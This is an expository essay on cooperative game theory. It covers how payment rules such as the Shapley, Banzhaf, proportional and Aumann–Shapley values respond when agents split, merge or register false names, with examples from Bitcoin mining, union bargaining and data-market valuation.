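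To make splitting unprofitable, a rule must withhold most of the budget when many agents are necessary. Suppose it pays each of $n$ necessary agents $x_n$ out of a budget of 1. If one of $n-1$ necessary agents splits in two, its total share goes from $x_{n-1}$ to $2x_n$, so the split is unprofitable only if $x_n \le x_{n-1}/2$. A single agent gets at most 1, so two get at most 1/2 each, three at most 1/4 each, and $n$ at most $1/2^{n-1}$ each. With ten necessary agents, the rule can pay out at most 10/512 of the budget, or about 2%.

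If we exclude unanimity games, where no agent can produce anything alone, a rule can balance the budget, ignore names and never reward splitting. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, mention the rule that divides everything among the agents who would produce the most alone. In games where separate groups never lose by joining forces, the parts of a split agent can't all be as productive alone as the whole agent was, so splitting doesn't increase the agent's share. The rule does fail in unanimity games, because all agents tie at zero and each new name joins the tie. It also may give nothing to an agent who contributes nearly as much as the winner, and it strongly encourages merging. Equal division has the opposite problem, because it rewards splitting but never merging.

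Knudsen and Østerdal prove that no rule of this kind can prevent both profitable merging and profitable splitting, even if every agent is productive alone. In their example, A and B produce 1 each alone and C produces 2. A and B together produce 4, C with either of them produces 3, and all three produce 6. If neither merging nor splitting is ever profitable, a merged agent must get exactly what its members got in total before. Applying this to two different mergers leads to a contradiction.

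- If A and B merge, the pair can produce 4 alone, C can produce 2, and together they produce 6. The same game arises when three independent agents produce 2 each and two of them merge. Those three would get 2 each, so the merged pair must get 4. That leaves 2 for C, and since A and B are interchangeable, they get 2 each. B and C therefore get 4 between them.
- If B and C merge, the pair can produce 3 alone, A can produce 1, and together they produce 6. The same game arises from four identical agents who produce 1 each in any group of up to three, and 6 as a group of four, when three of them merge. Those four would get 1.5 each, so B and C must get 4.5 between them.

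A rule that pays the same however the agents are counted therefore has to miss the budget or use information that the value function doesn't contain. Payments under the Banzhaf value miss the budget. Proportional division and Aumann–Shapley division balance it, but they require a measure of how much each agent brings. (Evidence about who stands behind each name is another kind of outside information.)

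### The Banzhaf value

John Banzhaf introduced this value in 1965 to measure voting power, and Guillermo Owen later extended it to other games. It is a plain average of an agent's marginal contributions to all the coalitions of the others:

$$\beta_i(v) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

This is what agent $i$ would add on average if each other agent were independently present with probability $1/2$. Agent $i$ completes a coalition $T$ only if the other $|T|-1$ members are all present, so it receives $d(T)/2^{|T|-1}$ from each dividend, whereas the Shapley value would give it $d(T)/|T|$.

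Each additional member halves an agent's part of a dividend, which exactly offsets the effect of counting one agent as two. Let $T$ be a set of $t$ other agents. As in the previous section, a split of $i$ into $i'$ and $i''$ breaks the old dividend $d(T \cup \{i\})$ into three parts. The two names together receive

$$\frac{d'(T \cup \{i'\})}{2^t} + \frac{d'(T \cup \{i''\})}{2^t} + 2 \cdot \frac{d'(T \cup \{i', i''\})}{2^{t+1}} = \frac{d(T \cup \{i\})}{2^t}$$

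which is what $i$ received from that dividend before. So when two agents merge, the merged agent gets the sum of what they got separately. Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, used this property, now known as 2-efficiency, as an axiom.

Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, shows that only the Banzhaf value satisfies both 2-efficiency and the dummy property, which requires that an agent who adds the same amount to every coalition receive that amount. He doesn't assume symmetry, because it follows from these two conditions.

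Suppose three necessary agents in the unanimity game receive $a$, $b$ and $c$. If the third merges into the first, the merged agent must get $a + c$. If it merges into the second, the merged agent must get $b + c$. Both mergers leave the same two-agent game, so in that game the first agent gets $a + c$ and the second gets $b + c$. If these two also merge, a single agent produces everything and gets 1, so $a + b + 2c = 1$. Exchanging the roles gives $a + 2b + c = 1$ and $2a + b + c = 1$. The only solution is 1/4 for each agent, so any rule that meets these two conditions leaves a quarter of the budget unpaid here. A share of 1/4 is also the most that the earlier bound allows, and the Banzhaf value reaches that bound for any number of necessary agents.

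When one agent splits into two, the Banzhaf value can leave part of the budget unpaid by reducing other agents' shares. In the factory with one owner and ten workers, all the dividends belong to pairs, so the Banzhaf value gives 5 to the owner and 0.5 to each worker, just as the Shapley value does. With two owners and two keys, each dividend belongs to a coalition of three, and each member gets a quarter of it. The owners get 2.5 each, or 5 together as before, so the owner has no reason to invent a second name. But each worker's pay falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the workers still have a reason to care whether there is one. The payments total 7.5, leaving 2.5 unpaid.

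Payments can also exceed the budget, as in the three-agent example with a budget of 10 and Banzhaf values totaling 12. This is harmless when the values only measure voting power, but someone dividing a prize pool has to scale the payments to fit the budget. Scaling restores the gain from splitting. In the factory with two keys, scaling the total payments from 7.5 up to 10 raises the owners' combined share to 6.67, the same as under the Shapley value. In the unanimity game with three necessary names, scaling raises each name's share from 1/4 to 1/3, and A again collects 2/3.

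Even without scaling, 2-efficiency covers only two names at a time. If A splits into $k$ necessary names in the two-agent unanimity game, each gets $1/2^k$, so A's total is $k/2^k$. That is 1/2 for one or two names, 3/8 for three and 1/4 for four. If A splits in two and then splits one of those names again, the two newest names together still get 1/4, but A's other name drops from 1/4 to 1/8. Three names can therefore raise their total from 3/8 to 1/2 by merging into one.

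With a different value function, three names can also raise an agent's total. Suppose an agent who can earn 1 alone splits into three names, any two of which are enough to earn 1. Each name adds 1 when exactly one of the other two is present, which has probability 1/2, so together they get 1.5 for a project worth 1. The Banzhaf value therefore isn't false-name-proof in general, even if the organizer is willing to pay more or less than the budget.

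Burnat and Davidson simulated a data market in which eight sellers each supplied 60 examples to train a classifier. When one seller divided its examples among three accounts, its total payment rose by 60% on average under the Shapley value and fell by 7% under the unscaled Banzhaf value. The Shapley gain was 37% with two accounts and 78% with four. If all eight agents were necessary, using three names would raise an agent's share by 140%. The simulated gains are well below that, but still large for data that has no special complementarity built in. A likely reason is that parts of one dataset overlap in what they teach the model, and the overlap matters less once other sellers' data is present. The synergy between the parts is then negative at first and rises toward zero as other sellers join, and rising synergy makes splitting profitable under the Shapley value.

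### Proportional division

If all the agents contribute the same kind of thing, the organizer can measure how much each one contributes and divide the budget in proportion. In the squared-mass example, this gives the same shares as the Shapley value. If a coalition is worth the cube of its total mass, the shares differ. With masses 3 and 2, A is worth 27 alone, B is worth 8 alone, and together they are worth 125. The Shapley value gives A 72, the average of 27 and 117 (125 − 8), and gives B the remaining 53. Proportional division gives A 75, three fifths of 125, and gives B 50.

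Let $f(x)$ be the value of a total input $x$, with $f(0) = 0$. The Shapley value matches proportional division when $f(x) = ax + bx^2$. Agent $i$ gets $am_i$ from the linear part and $bm_iM$ from the quadratic part, which add up to $m_i(a + bM)$, its proportional share of $f(M)$.

No other smooth function works. For two agents with inputs $x$ and $y$, the Shapley shares differ by $f(x) - f(y)$ and the proportional shares differ by $f(x+y)(x-y)/(x+y)$. If the two methods always agree, then with $x = n$ and $y = 1$,

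$$f(n+1) = \frac{n+1}{n-1}\,\bigl[f(n) - f(1)\bigr] \qquad \text{for } n \ge 2$$

So $f(1)$ and $f(2)$ determine $f(3)$, then $f(4)$, and so on. Exactly one function of the form $ax + bx^2$ has the given values at 1 and 2. It also satisfies this equation, so $f$ must equal it at every whole number. The same argument with smaller and smaller units covers the numbers in between. Functions of this form are also the ones for which all synergies are between pairs, and the previous section showed that splitting leaves Shapley shares unchanged in that case.

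For other functions, the organizer has to choose which property to keep. In the cubic example, the Shapley value satisfies balanced contributions, since each agent's presence raises the other's share by 45. Proportional division doesn't, since B's presence raises A's share by 48 but A's presence raises B's by only 42. But proportional division pays the same for a unit of mass whoever holds it, so an agent can't gain by splitting, merging or giving some of its mass to a friend.

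Bitcoin uses proportional division for a fixed budget among agents whom nobody can count. Operators called miners run computers that compete to add the next block of transactions, and the system pays a fixed reward for each block. A miner's chance of winning the reward is proportional to its computing power, and it can use as many accounts as it likes. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, asked which other rules would have been possible. They considered rules that base expected payments only on the list of computing powers, and required that

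- the payments add up to the reward,
- reordering the miners makes no difference, so equal computing power earns equal pay,
- no miner can gain by splitting, and
- no group can make every member better off by merging and then sharing the proceeds in proportion to computing power.

Only proportional division satisfies all four conditions. The proof works by breaking large miners into units. If every miner has a computing power of 1, they all get the same share. Suppose instead that one miner has 3 and two have 1. If the large miner split into three units, there would be five equal miners, each with 1/5 of the reward. The large miner must get at least 3/5, or it would split. It also can't get more than 3/5, or three of the five equal miners would merge. The two small miners get equal parts of the remaining 2/5. The same comparison works for lists with two large miners, because breaking up either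 one gives a list for which the shares are already known. Repeating this step extends the result to any number of large miners.

Paying miners in proportion to the square or the square root of their computing power shows why both manipulation conditions are necessary. In this example, one miner has a computing power of 2 and two others have 1 each.

| Pay in proportion to | The miner with 2 | After it splits into 1 and 1 | The two miners with 1, together | After they merge |
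|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Square of power | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Square root of power | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

If shares are proportional to the square of each agent's computing power, agents can gain by merging but never by splitting. Using square roots instead reverses this. Chen and colleagues point out that a system could implement such rules by estimating everyone's computing power from the number of solutions they find to easier puzzles, then paying by almost any formula.

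More rules become possible if the system may keep some of the reward. It could, for instance, pay out a fraction that rises with total computing power and divide it in proportion to each miner's computing power. The fraction must not fall as the total grows, or a miner could gain by switching off some of its machines. A stranger rule that also passes the tests divides the reward proportionally unless one miner has more than half of the computing power, in which case that miner gets its proportional share and everyone else gets nothing. To exclude this rule, Chen and colleagues have to strengthen the condition on merging by counting a merger as profitable when some members gain and none lose.

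Miners who dislike risk may gain by merging even if their expected payments stay the same. Bitcoin pays the whole reward to one randomly chosen miner. Two miners who each have a 1% chance of winning can merge, win with a 2% chance and split the reward equally. Each then expects the same payment as before but gets half as much twice as often, which a risk-averse miner prefers. Chen and colleagues prove that if one miner wins everything and miners are risk-averse, no rule that ever pays anything can treat miners alike and prevent both splitting and merging. They take the popularity of mining pools as evidence that real miners are risk-averse. Paying each miner its fraction of every reward with certainty would remove this reason to merge.

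Proportional division works for Bitcoin because units of computing power are interchangeable. Most joint projects have no such common unit. The factory has keys and labor, and nobody can say how many hours of work a key is worth. Even with a common unit, proportional division ignores differences in what the units achieve. If B's 2 units of matter were useless, B would still get 40% of the budget, which violates the null-agent condition.

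*Characterization of additive cost sharing methods* (Moulin and Vohra, 2003) describes this as a choice between two incompatible principles, both in common use. Postal services, for example, charge the same for rural and urban letters despite their different costs, but charge more for international letters.

Proportional division gives the same shares however the agents are counted only if the measured inputs of the parts add up to the input of the whole. If the cubic example used each agent's value alone, 27 and 8, instead of mass, A would get 96.4 and B 28.6. But if A split into masses of 2 and 1, its two names would be worth 8 and 1 alone, and its total would fall to 66.2. A would then gain by merging them, for the same reason as with squares.

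### Aumann–Shapley division

If A splits its 3 units in the cubic example into 1 and 2 while B stays whole, A's total under the Shapley value rises from 72 to 76. Suppose A keeps going and divides its mass into ever smaller pieces. When B joins, some fraction $t$ of A's mass is already there, and in the limit every fraction between 0 and 1 is equally likely. B therefore receives

$$\int_0^1 \bigl[(3t+2)^3 - (3t)^3\bigr]\,dt = 44$$

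and A gets 81. B can do the same, which gives four possible results.

| | B stays whole | B splits without end |
|---|---|---|
| A stays whole | A 72, B 53 | A 66, B 59 |
| A splits without end | A 81, B 44 | A 75, B 50 |

A gains 9 by splitting without end, and B gains 6 by doing the same, whatever the other does. If both split this way, they get 75 and 50, the proportional shares, which leaves B worse off than if neither had split. With other value functions, agents gain by merging instead. For example, if a coalition's value is its total mass raised to the power 1.5, two of three agents with mass 1 each can raise their combined Shapley share from 3.46 to 3.51 by merging.

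Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed a method in 1974 that makes this contest pointless. It divides everyone's input into infinitesimal pieces from the start, treats each piece as an agent, and pays each real agent the total for its pieces. When a fraction $t$ of all the pieces has arrived in random order, almost exactly that fraction of each agent's input is present. A piece of agent $i$'s input is therefore worth its marginal product at that point, and averaging over $t$ gives

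$$\text{share of } i = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(t x_1, \dots, t x_n)\,dt$$

where $x_i$ is the amount that $i$ brings and $f$ gives the value of any combination of amounts. Added together, the integrals track the growth of $f$ from no input to full input, so the shares add up to the budget. If all the inputs are of one kind, only their sum matters and the formula reduces to proportional division. In the cubic example it gives 75 and 50 immediately.

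Aumann–Shapley division, unlike proportional division, can handle inputs of different kinds. Suppose A brings 2 units of one input and B brings 1 unit of another, and amounts $a$ and $b$ of these inputs produce $a^2b$. The budget is 4. With two agents, the Shapley value gives each 2, since neither produces anything alone. Aumann–Shapley division gives A 8/3 and B 4/3. A gets 4/3 per unit, and this price is the same however many people own the units. An input that never adds anything has a price of zero, so useless matter no longer gets a share.

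But the method requires knowing what a fraction of each input would produce, which an ordinary value function doesn't specify. In the factory, the owner's share depends on what partial ownership would produce. The share stays at 5 if ownership is divided machine by machine, but if it is divided into keys that are all necessary, the workers' share approaches zero as the number of keys grows.

Many inputs also come in whole units. Sprumont (2005), in *On the discrete version of the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method*, studies agents who each request a whole number of units of their own good and share the total cost. His version treats every unit as a separate agent, uses the unit's Shapley value as its price and charges each original agent for the units it requested. If the cost is $a^2b$, and A requests 2 units and B requests 1, each of A's units has a price of 7/6 and B's unit has a price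 of 5/3. A therefore pays 7/3, or about 2.33.

The size of a unit affects the result, much as the number of agents did. If the goods come in half units and the cost formula stays the same, A pays 2.50. As the units shrink, its charge approaches 8/3, or about 2.67. When all the goods are of one kind, the unit doesn't matter, because the method is proportional for any unit. Otherwise, someone has to choose the unit. This is still better than counting agents if the unit is physically fixed, such as one ticket or one container, because opening a new account doesn't change it.

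Sprumont proves that this is the only method that satisfies additivity, the dummy condition and an axiom he calls No Merging or Splitting. Under the dummy condition, an agent whose demand never affects the cost pays nothing. No Merging or Splitting means agents never profit from dividing their requests among several names or combining them under one. He also proves a version of the theorem in which agents whose goods are perfect substitutes must pay the same total however they distribute the units among themselves. *Monotonicity and the Aumann‐Shapley cost-sharing method in the discrete case* (2014) derives the same method without additivity, using No Merging or Splitting and a monotonicity condition. The Shapley value can also be derived without additivity.

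If agents can make side payments, the splitting axiom must require that splits and mergers leave every agent's charge the same, not just the total for the agent that splits. Bahel and Trudeau (2013), in *Consistency requirements and pattern methods in cost sharing problems with technological cooperation*, give an example in which an agent pays 4 whether it splits or not, but its split lowers another agent's charge from 2 to 1. The other agent could gain by paying the first agent less than 1 to split. The Banzhaf value does not meet this stronger requirement, since a split that leaves the owner's total unchanged can halve the workers' pay.

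Bahel and Trudeau also let agents contribute something other than units of demand. For example, a country might let a gas pipeline cross its territory without taking any gas, which lowers the cost for everyone else. Infinitely many methods reward such help and still prevent agents from gaining by splitting or merging their demands. But agents may also be able to hide what they can contribute, for instance by splitting in two and pretending that one of the names has worse technology. Among the methods that meet Bahel and Trudeau's basic conditions, only one version of Aumann–Shapley division, which pays the country nothing, also prevents agents from gaining this way.

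## Should a group be paid as one agent or as many?

A1, A2 and B produce 100 if all three take part and nothing otherwise. A1 and A2 form a group, which might be a household, a firm or a union. Everyone knows who belongs to it, so the only dispute is whether to pay it as one agent or two. If the group counts as one agent, it and B get 50 each. If its members count separately, each of the three agents gets 33.3, so the group gets 66.7.

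Some rules use both the list of agents and the list of groups. The table compares two of them with these two simple answers. It also includes a variant of the game in which A1 needs only one partner, either A2 or B, to produce the 100.

| Rule | All three are necessary | A1 needs either A2 or B |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, group as one agent | group 50, B 50 | group 100, B 0 |
| Individual Shapley values, added up | group 66.7, B 33.3 | group 83.3, B 16.7 |
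| Owen value | A1 25, A2 25, B 50 | A1 75, A2 25, B 0 |
| Weighted Shapley value, weights equal to group size | group 66.7, B 33.3 | group 100, B 0 |

### How the rules work

Treating the group as one agent means applying the Shapley value to a smaller game in which the agents are groups (B is a group of one). Shapley's axioms then hold for groups, so two groups that add the same amounts get the same share, whatever their sizes. The rule doesn't determine how a group's members divide its share.

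Adding up individual Shapley values ignores the groups, and Shapley's axioms hold for individuals. In the variant, B gets 16.7 because in some orderings it joins A1 before A2 does, which can't happen if A1 and A2 always act together.

Guillermo Owen's 1977 value applies the Shapley value twice, first between groups and then within each group. The second step uses what each part of a group would get if the other members left and that part bargained with the other groups. In the variant, A1 would get 50 without A2, because it would still have B as a partner. A2 would get nothing without A1, and the two together would get 100. Applying the Shapley value to these amounts gives A1 75 and A2 25. The option of working with B therefore raises A1's share within the group, even though the group never uses that option.

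A weighted Shapley value divides each dividend in proportion to fixed weights $w_i$ instead of equally:

$$\varphi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in T} w_j}\, d(T)$$

With weights of 2 for the group and 1 for B, the group gets two thirds of any dividend the two create together. *On Weighted Shapley Values* (Kalai and Samet, 1987) shows that the group's payment is also its average marginal contribution over joining orders. The orders are no longer equally likely, and here the group joins last with probability 2/3.

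Kalai and Samet derive these rules, including versions where some weights are zero, without assuming symmetry. They keep budget balance, additivity and the null-agent condition, and require that no share be negative if adding members never lowers a coalition's value. Their last axiom concerns partners, meaning agents who add nothing to any coalition of outsiders unless all the partners are present. If partners pooled their shares and divided the pool in a unanimity game of their own, each should get the same share as before.

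These axioms don't determine the weights. But if partners merge and add their weights, nobody else's share changes. When all three agents are necessary, A1 and A2 are partners with a weight of 1 each, so the merged group has a weight of 2 and still gets 66.7.

Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga (2008), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Three Values in Games with Coalition Structure*, show exactly where the Owen value and a size-weighted rule disagree. Both satisfy five conditions:

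- the shares add up to the budget,
- the shares are additive (and scale with the game),
- removing a group whose members never add anything leaves the other shares unchanged,
- two members of the same group would lose equal amounts if the other left, and
- the payments within a group depend only on what its members can produce, alone or with other groups that take part as a whole.

One more condition, on how to divide the budget when every agent is necessary, determines the rule. In that case, the Owen value gives each group the same total, while the size-weighted rule gives each agent the same amount. So someone who accepts the five conditions only has to decide how to divide the budget in our first game.

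The ordinary Shapley value also pays each agent the same amount in that game, and it satisfies the first four of the five conditions but not the last, which Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga call coordination. Under coordination, B's share in the variant doesn't depend on whether B could work with A1 alone. This seems right if a contract binds A1 and A2 to act together, but it is much harder to justify if A1 can leave the group and work with B.

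### The joint-bargaining paradox

John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that people who join forces to bargain can end up worse off, even though people often form unions and cartels to strengthen their bargaining position. This is known as the joint-bargaining paradox. When all three agents are necessary, A1 and A2 get 66.7 between them if they bargain separately and 50 if they bargain as one. Bargaining as one reverses the earlier gain from splitting, and the 16.7 they lose goes to B, which did not join them.

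In the variant, joining forces raises the group's total from 83.3 to 100, because A1 can no longer choose B over A2. With three agents, merging two of them changes the pair's total by minus one sixth of the trio's dividend. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) discusses an example by Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis in which information determines whether merging raises or lowers the pair's total. If everyone is fully informed, two traders can produce 2.5 together, the trio's dividend is −3/8, and merging raises each trader's share from 1.219 to 1.25. If private information limits the two traders to 2, the trio's dividend is 1/8, and merging lowers each share from 1.135 to 1.125.

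The paradox isn't unique to the Shapley value. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, find it in an extension of the Nash bargaining solution, another standard theory of how people divide a gain. In their model, forming a coalition is unprofitable in pure bargaining, where nothing happens without everyone's agreement, but it can be profitable in other situations. For example, in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, they show that cable operators in two separate markets can gain bargaining power against broadcasters by integrating. Even when a group gains, some members may lose. Upmann and Müller (2013), in *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions*, find that at least one of two types of workers does better with its own union than with a joint one.

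One explanation for the paradox is that people who merge give up their separate "rights to talk" and keep only one. Vidal-Puga models a right to talk as a chance to propose a division. The group makes the next proposal with probability $p$, and otherwise B does. If the other side rejects the proposal, either bargaining starts again, with probability $\rho$, or the proposer leaves for good and nobody produces anything.

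Rejecting a proposal is therefore worth $\rho$ times a side's expected share. The proposer offers just that much and keeps the rest. If $x$ is the group's expected share, then

$$x = p\,[100 - \rho(100 - x)] + (1-p)\,\rho x$$

which gives $x = 100p$. If both sides are equally likely to propose, the group gets 50, as under the Owen value. If the chance of proposing is proportional to the number of members, $p$ is 2/3 and the group gets 66.7. In this model the paradox comes entirely from giving a group of two the same chance to propose as a single person.

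Size weights remove the paradox in the traders' example too. Under either assumption about information, each trader gains 1/32 by merging. In general, when two of three agents merge and get a weight of 2, their total changes by one sixth of the sum of the dividends that each creates with the outsider. These dividends are the same in both versions of the example.

But dividends can be negative. Suppose any one of A1, A2 and B can earn the 100 alone, and more agents add nothing. A1 and A2 get 66.7 between them if they stay separate. As a group with weight 2, they get only 33.3, because two thirds of a dividend of −100 is added to the 100 they can earn without B. Vidal-Puga's bargaining model excludes games like this, but applying the weights mechanically to overlapping contributions would bring back the paradox.

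### Should heads count?

Kalai and Samet argue that equal shares seem unjustified when the agents represent constituencies of very different sizes, such as parties or cities. They prove that, in two special cases, weighting groups by size gives each group the sum of its members' Shapley values, although the two cases use the weights in opposite ways.

If a group can act only when all its members agree, the 100 requires A1, A2 and B, and the group gets 66.7. If any member can act for the group, the 100 requires B and either A1 or A2. B then contributes 100 unless it comes first in the order, so its share is 66.7 and the group gets 33.3. Adding members raises the group's share in the first case and lowers it in the second, so the number of members alone doesn't determine whether a group should get more or less.

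Weighting groups by size also rewards a group for adding members who contribute nothing. Suppose A1 and B can produce the 100 together. If A1 forms a group with A2, who adds nothing, the Owen value still gives A1 and B 50 each. With size weights, the group gets 66.7. One version gives all of this to A1, while the version from Vidal-Puga's bargaining model gives A1 58.3 and A2 8.3.

Vidal-Puga defends this result with Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz's observation that someone who says "I will have to check this with my wife/husband" may get a better deal, because the other side has to convince two people. I find this an unconvincing case for size weights. If the spouse can block the deal, all three people are necessary, and the ordinary Shapley value already gives the couple 66.7. Otherwise, B has little reason to pay more.

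Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga also point to the Basque parliament elected in 2001. One party had 3 seats and could never change which side reached the 38 votes needed to win, yet it joined a minority government with the largest party, which had 33. This suggests a party can matter without being decisive in a vote. But a government may want partners for reasons a voting game leaves out, so the example doesn't show that a party's size should earn it a share in general.

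Equal shares for groups make more sense when each group sends one delegate and all delegates have the same power. Even then, the organizer needs a reason for recognizing these groups and not others, since a large group could ask for two delegates.

### Mergers and the core

The joint-bargaining paradox concerns what a group gains or loses compared with its members' separate shares. The core concerns whether any coalition could do better by leaving. It is the set of divisions of the budget that give every coalition at least what it can produce alone. Choosing a division from the core may not also prevent manipulation by merging or splitting.

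Knudsen and Østerdal prove that no rule that ignores names and always chooses from the core when it isn't empty can rule out profitable mergers in general. The variant is enough to prove this. The only division in its core gives A1 the whole 100, since A1 could otherwise make a better offer to A2 or B. If A2 and B merge, neither side can produce anything without the other, so a rule that ignores names must pay them equally. The merged agent then gets 50, while its members got nothing before.

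No such rule can prevent profitable splits either. Suppose two agents produce 2 each alone and 5 together, so each gets 2.5. One of them then splits into three parts, any two of which can still produce 2. In the core, each pair of parts must get at least 2, so the three parts together must get at least 3. The other agent must get at least 2, so the agent that split gets exactly 3, up from 2.5.

In convex games, where an agent's marginal contribution never falls as a coalition grows, the Dutta–Ray solution never makes merging profitable. It picks the most equal division in the core. When all three agents are necessary, it gives them 33.3 each, and A1 and A2 would lose by merging. Under the Shapley value, merging can be profitable even in convex games. For example, if four identical agents produce 1, 3, 6 or 9 when one, two, three or four take part, two of them can raise their combined share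 from 4.5 to 4.67 by merging.

Another core rule never makes splitting profitable in convex games where every agent can produce something alone. It adds agents in order of how much the whole group would lose without them, starting with the smallest loss, and pays each agent what it adds to those already included. But the guarantee doesn't cover games like ours, where no agent can produce anything alone.

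### What mergers do to other agents

A merger also affects the agents outside it. *Balanced externalities and the Shapley value* (McQuillin and Sugden, 2018) uses these effects to characterize the Shapley value. It compares the effect on A1 if A2 merges with B with the effect on A2 if A1 merges with B.

In the variant, the Shapley shares are 66.7 for A1 and 16.7 each for A2 and B. A1's share falls to 50 if A2 merges with B, and A2's share falls to zero if A1 merges with B. The agent left out loses 16.7 either way, so neither A1 nor A2 can threaten the other with a more damaging merger.

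All semivalues balance the effects of mergers in this way. The Shapley value is the only rule that also pays out exactly the full budget and divides the gains from cooperation equally between any two agents. A weaker form of the merger condition is enough to prove uniqueness. For any two agents, there must be some third agent for whom the first agent's loss is no worse than the second's.

This leads to the individuals' ordinary Shapley values, which seems to support counting individuals, but it assumes that A1 and A2, once merged, act as one party and split the gains equally with B. McQuillin and Sugden acknowledge the implicit assumption that past mergers don't affect later bargaining. Someone who thinks a merged pair should keep two rights to talk would reject that assumption.

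### The Faithful Group Shapley Value

The choice of unit affects what people earn when they sell data in batches. In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) consider sellers whose records train a machine-learning model. The value of a set of records is the model's performance after training on it. Several existing methods treat each seller's dataset as one agent, so a seller can gain by dividing a dataset between subsidiaries, which Lee and colleagues call a shell company attack.

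They prove that the attack pays on average under a condition on the learning curve. Suppose all records are drawn independently from the same source, and let $g(s)$ be the expected improvement from adding one record to $s$ others. Splitting a dataset raises its expected total payment if, for every $s$,

$$g(s) + g(s+2) > 2\,g(s+1)$$

This is the same as requiring a positive third difference, the condition from the earlier discussion of splitting. The third difference is positive when each extra record adds less than the one before but the drop gets smaller each time, as on many learning curves. For example, let the score be $1 - 2^{-x}$ for $x$ records. If A has two records, B has one and the budget is 100, A gets 64.3 as one agent and 66.7 as two. The theorem doesn't apply to a curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, because its third difference is negative in places. It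 also doesn't cover a seller whose data differs from everyone else's.

To prevent the attack, Lee and colleagues require faithfulness, meaning that a group's payment must not depend on how the other records are grouped. They combine this with budget balance, linearity, and versions of the symmetry and null-agent conditions based on each group's individual records. The only rule that satisfies all five conditions pays each group the sum of its records' individual Shapley values.

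We can illustrate the proof with our first game, treating A1, A2 and B as single records. If each forms its own group, the other axioms give each its Shapley value of 33.3. If A1 and A2 are then put in one group, B's group hasn't changed, so faithfulness keeps its payment at 33.3, and budget balance leaves 66.7 for the other group. The same argument works for any group, with every other record in a group of its own.

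Calculating the sum exactly takes far too long for a large dataset, because the number of coalitions doubles with each record. Lee and colleagues avoid estimating each record separately by writing the group's value as

$$\frac{s_0}{n}\,\bigl[U(N) - U(\emptyset)\bigr] + \sum_{s=1}^{n-1} T(s)$$

where the group has $s_0$ of the $n$ records. The group starts with a share of the total proportional to its size. Each $T(s)$ then corrects for whether its records are more or less useful than other people's in coalitions of size $s$.

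The group makes up about the same share of most random coalitions as it does of the full dataset. For large $s$, the algorithm therefore samples coalitions with roughly this mix and measures how the score changes when a record from the group replaces one from outside. It estimates the corrections for small coalitions directly. If the score is bounded and sufficiently stable, and the group holds a fixed fraction of the data, the number of evaluations grows roughly in proportion to $n$. Reaching the same accuracy by adding up separate estimates takes roughly $n^2$ evaluations.

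Lee and colleagues compared their algorithm with seven others on artificial games with 64, 128 and 256 agents, for which they knew the exact answers. When each algorithm used 20,000 evaluations, theirs had the lowest average error and was among the fastest.

They also fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on logos from four brands, with 30 images per brand. When they split Google's and Sprite's images into groups of 20 and 10, both brands' royalties rose substantially under the method that treats each group as one agent. Both even received more than Vodafone for images generated from the prompt "A logo by Vodafone". The royalties stayed stable under the faithful rule.

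In another experiment, they grouped 442 diabetes patients in seven ways by sex, age and body mass index, and measured how much each group's data helped to predict the disease's progression. When each group counted as one agent, each of the three age groups was the most valuable under at least one grouping. Under the faithful rule, the youngest group always came first. This stability is expected, because a sum of individual values can't depend on the grouping. The experiments mainly show that the older method's instability is large in practice and that the new algorithm's estimates are accurate enough to avoid it.

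### What is the smallest unit?

Faithfulness applies to different groupings of the same records, so it doesn't restrict what happens when someone changes the records. When all three agents are necessary, B can still raise its total from 33.3 to 50 by splitting its contribution into two necessary parts. The faithful rule allows this because its axioms apply only once the list of units is set.

Data sellers can often raise their share without creating a shell company, by splitting their records. A book can be one record or 300 pages, and a long conversation can be one record or many short exchanges. Suppose A and B have 50 identical records each, with the same score of $1 - 2^{-x}$ as before, so each gets half of the budget. If A cuts every record in two, and each half counts as half a record in the score, A's share rises to about 54% under the faithful rule, even though both sellers have the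 same data as before. The gain has the same source as in a shell company attack.

An organizer can prevent this by cutting everyone's data into pieces of a standard size. In this example, the shares then return to 50% each. The faithful rule works well with such a standard because sellers can't gain by regrouping the pieces. But when the data are of different kinds, the size of the pieces can still affect the shares, as it did for goods that come in whole units. Someone also has to decide how many words of text count as one unit if an image also counts as one.

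The problem is smaller when the units are people, because A1 can't split into two people. But many groups contribute more than their members' work. A firm might bring forty employees, ten patents and a building to a joint project, and a patent can cover one invention or several related ones.

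## How can shares be protected against invented identities?

Suppose a prize pool is open to anyone who signs up online. The organizer sees a list of names and what was contributed under each, but one person may have registered under several names. No rule that pays out the whole budget and treats interchangeable names alike can always prevent people from gaining by using several names, so the organizer needs to know more than the names and what they produce together.

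### Paying for skills

*Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) defines the value function on skills instead of agents. A skill can be any resource an agent brings. The organizer knows every skill anyone might have and what each set of skills can produce, but not how many agents there are. Agents can report their skills under as many names as they like. They can't claim a skill they lack, because they would fail when asked to use it. Two names also can't report the same skill.

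The organizer can then compute a Shapley value for each skill and pay each name for the skills reported under it. Splitting or merging names no longer matters, for the same reason that regrouping records doesn't matter under the Faithful Group Shapley Value. But agents may gain by hiding skills. Suppose skill a produces 100 together with either b or c. The Shapley values are 66.7 for a and 16.7 each for b and c. An agent who has both b and c gets 33.3 if it reports both. If it hides c, a and b are both necessary and the agent gets 50, because c no longer reduces b's marginal contribution.

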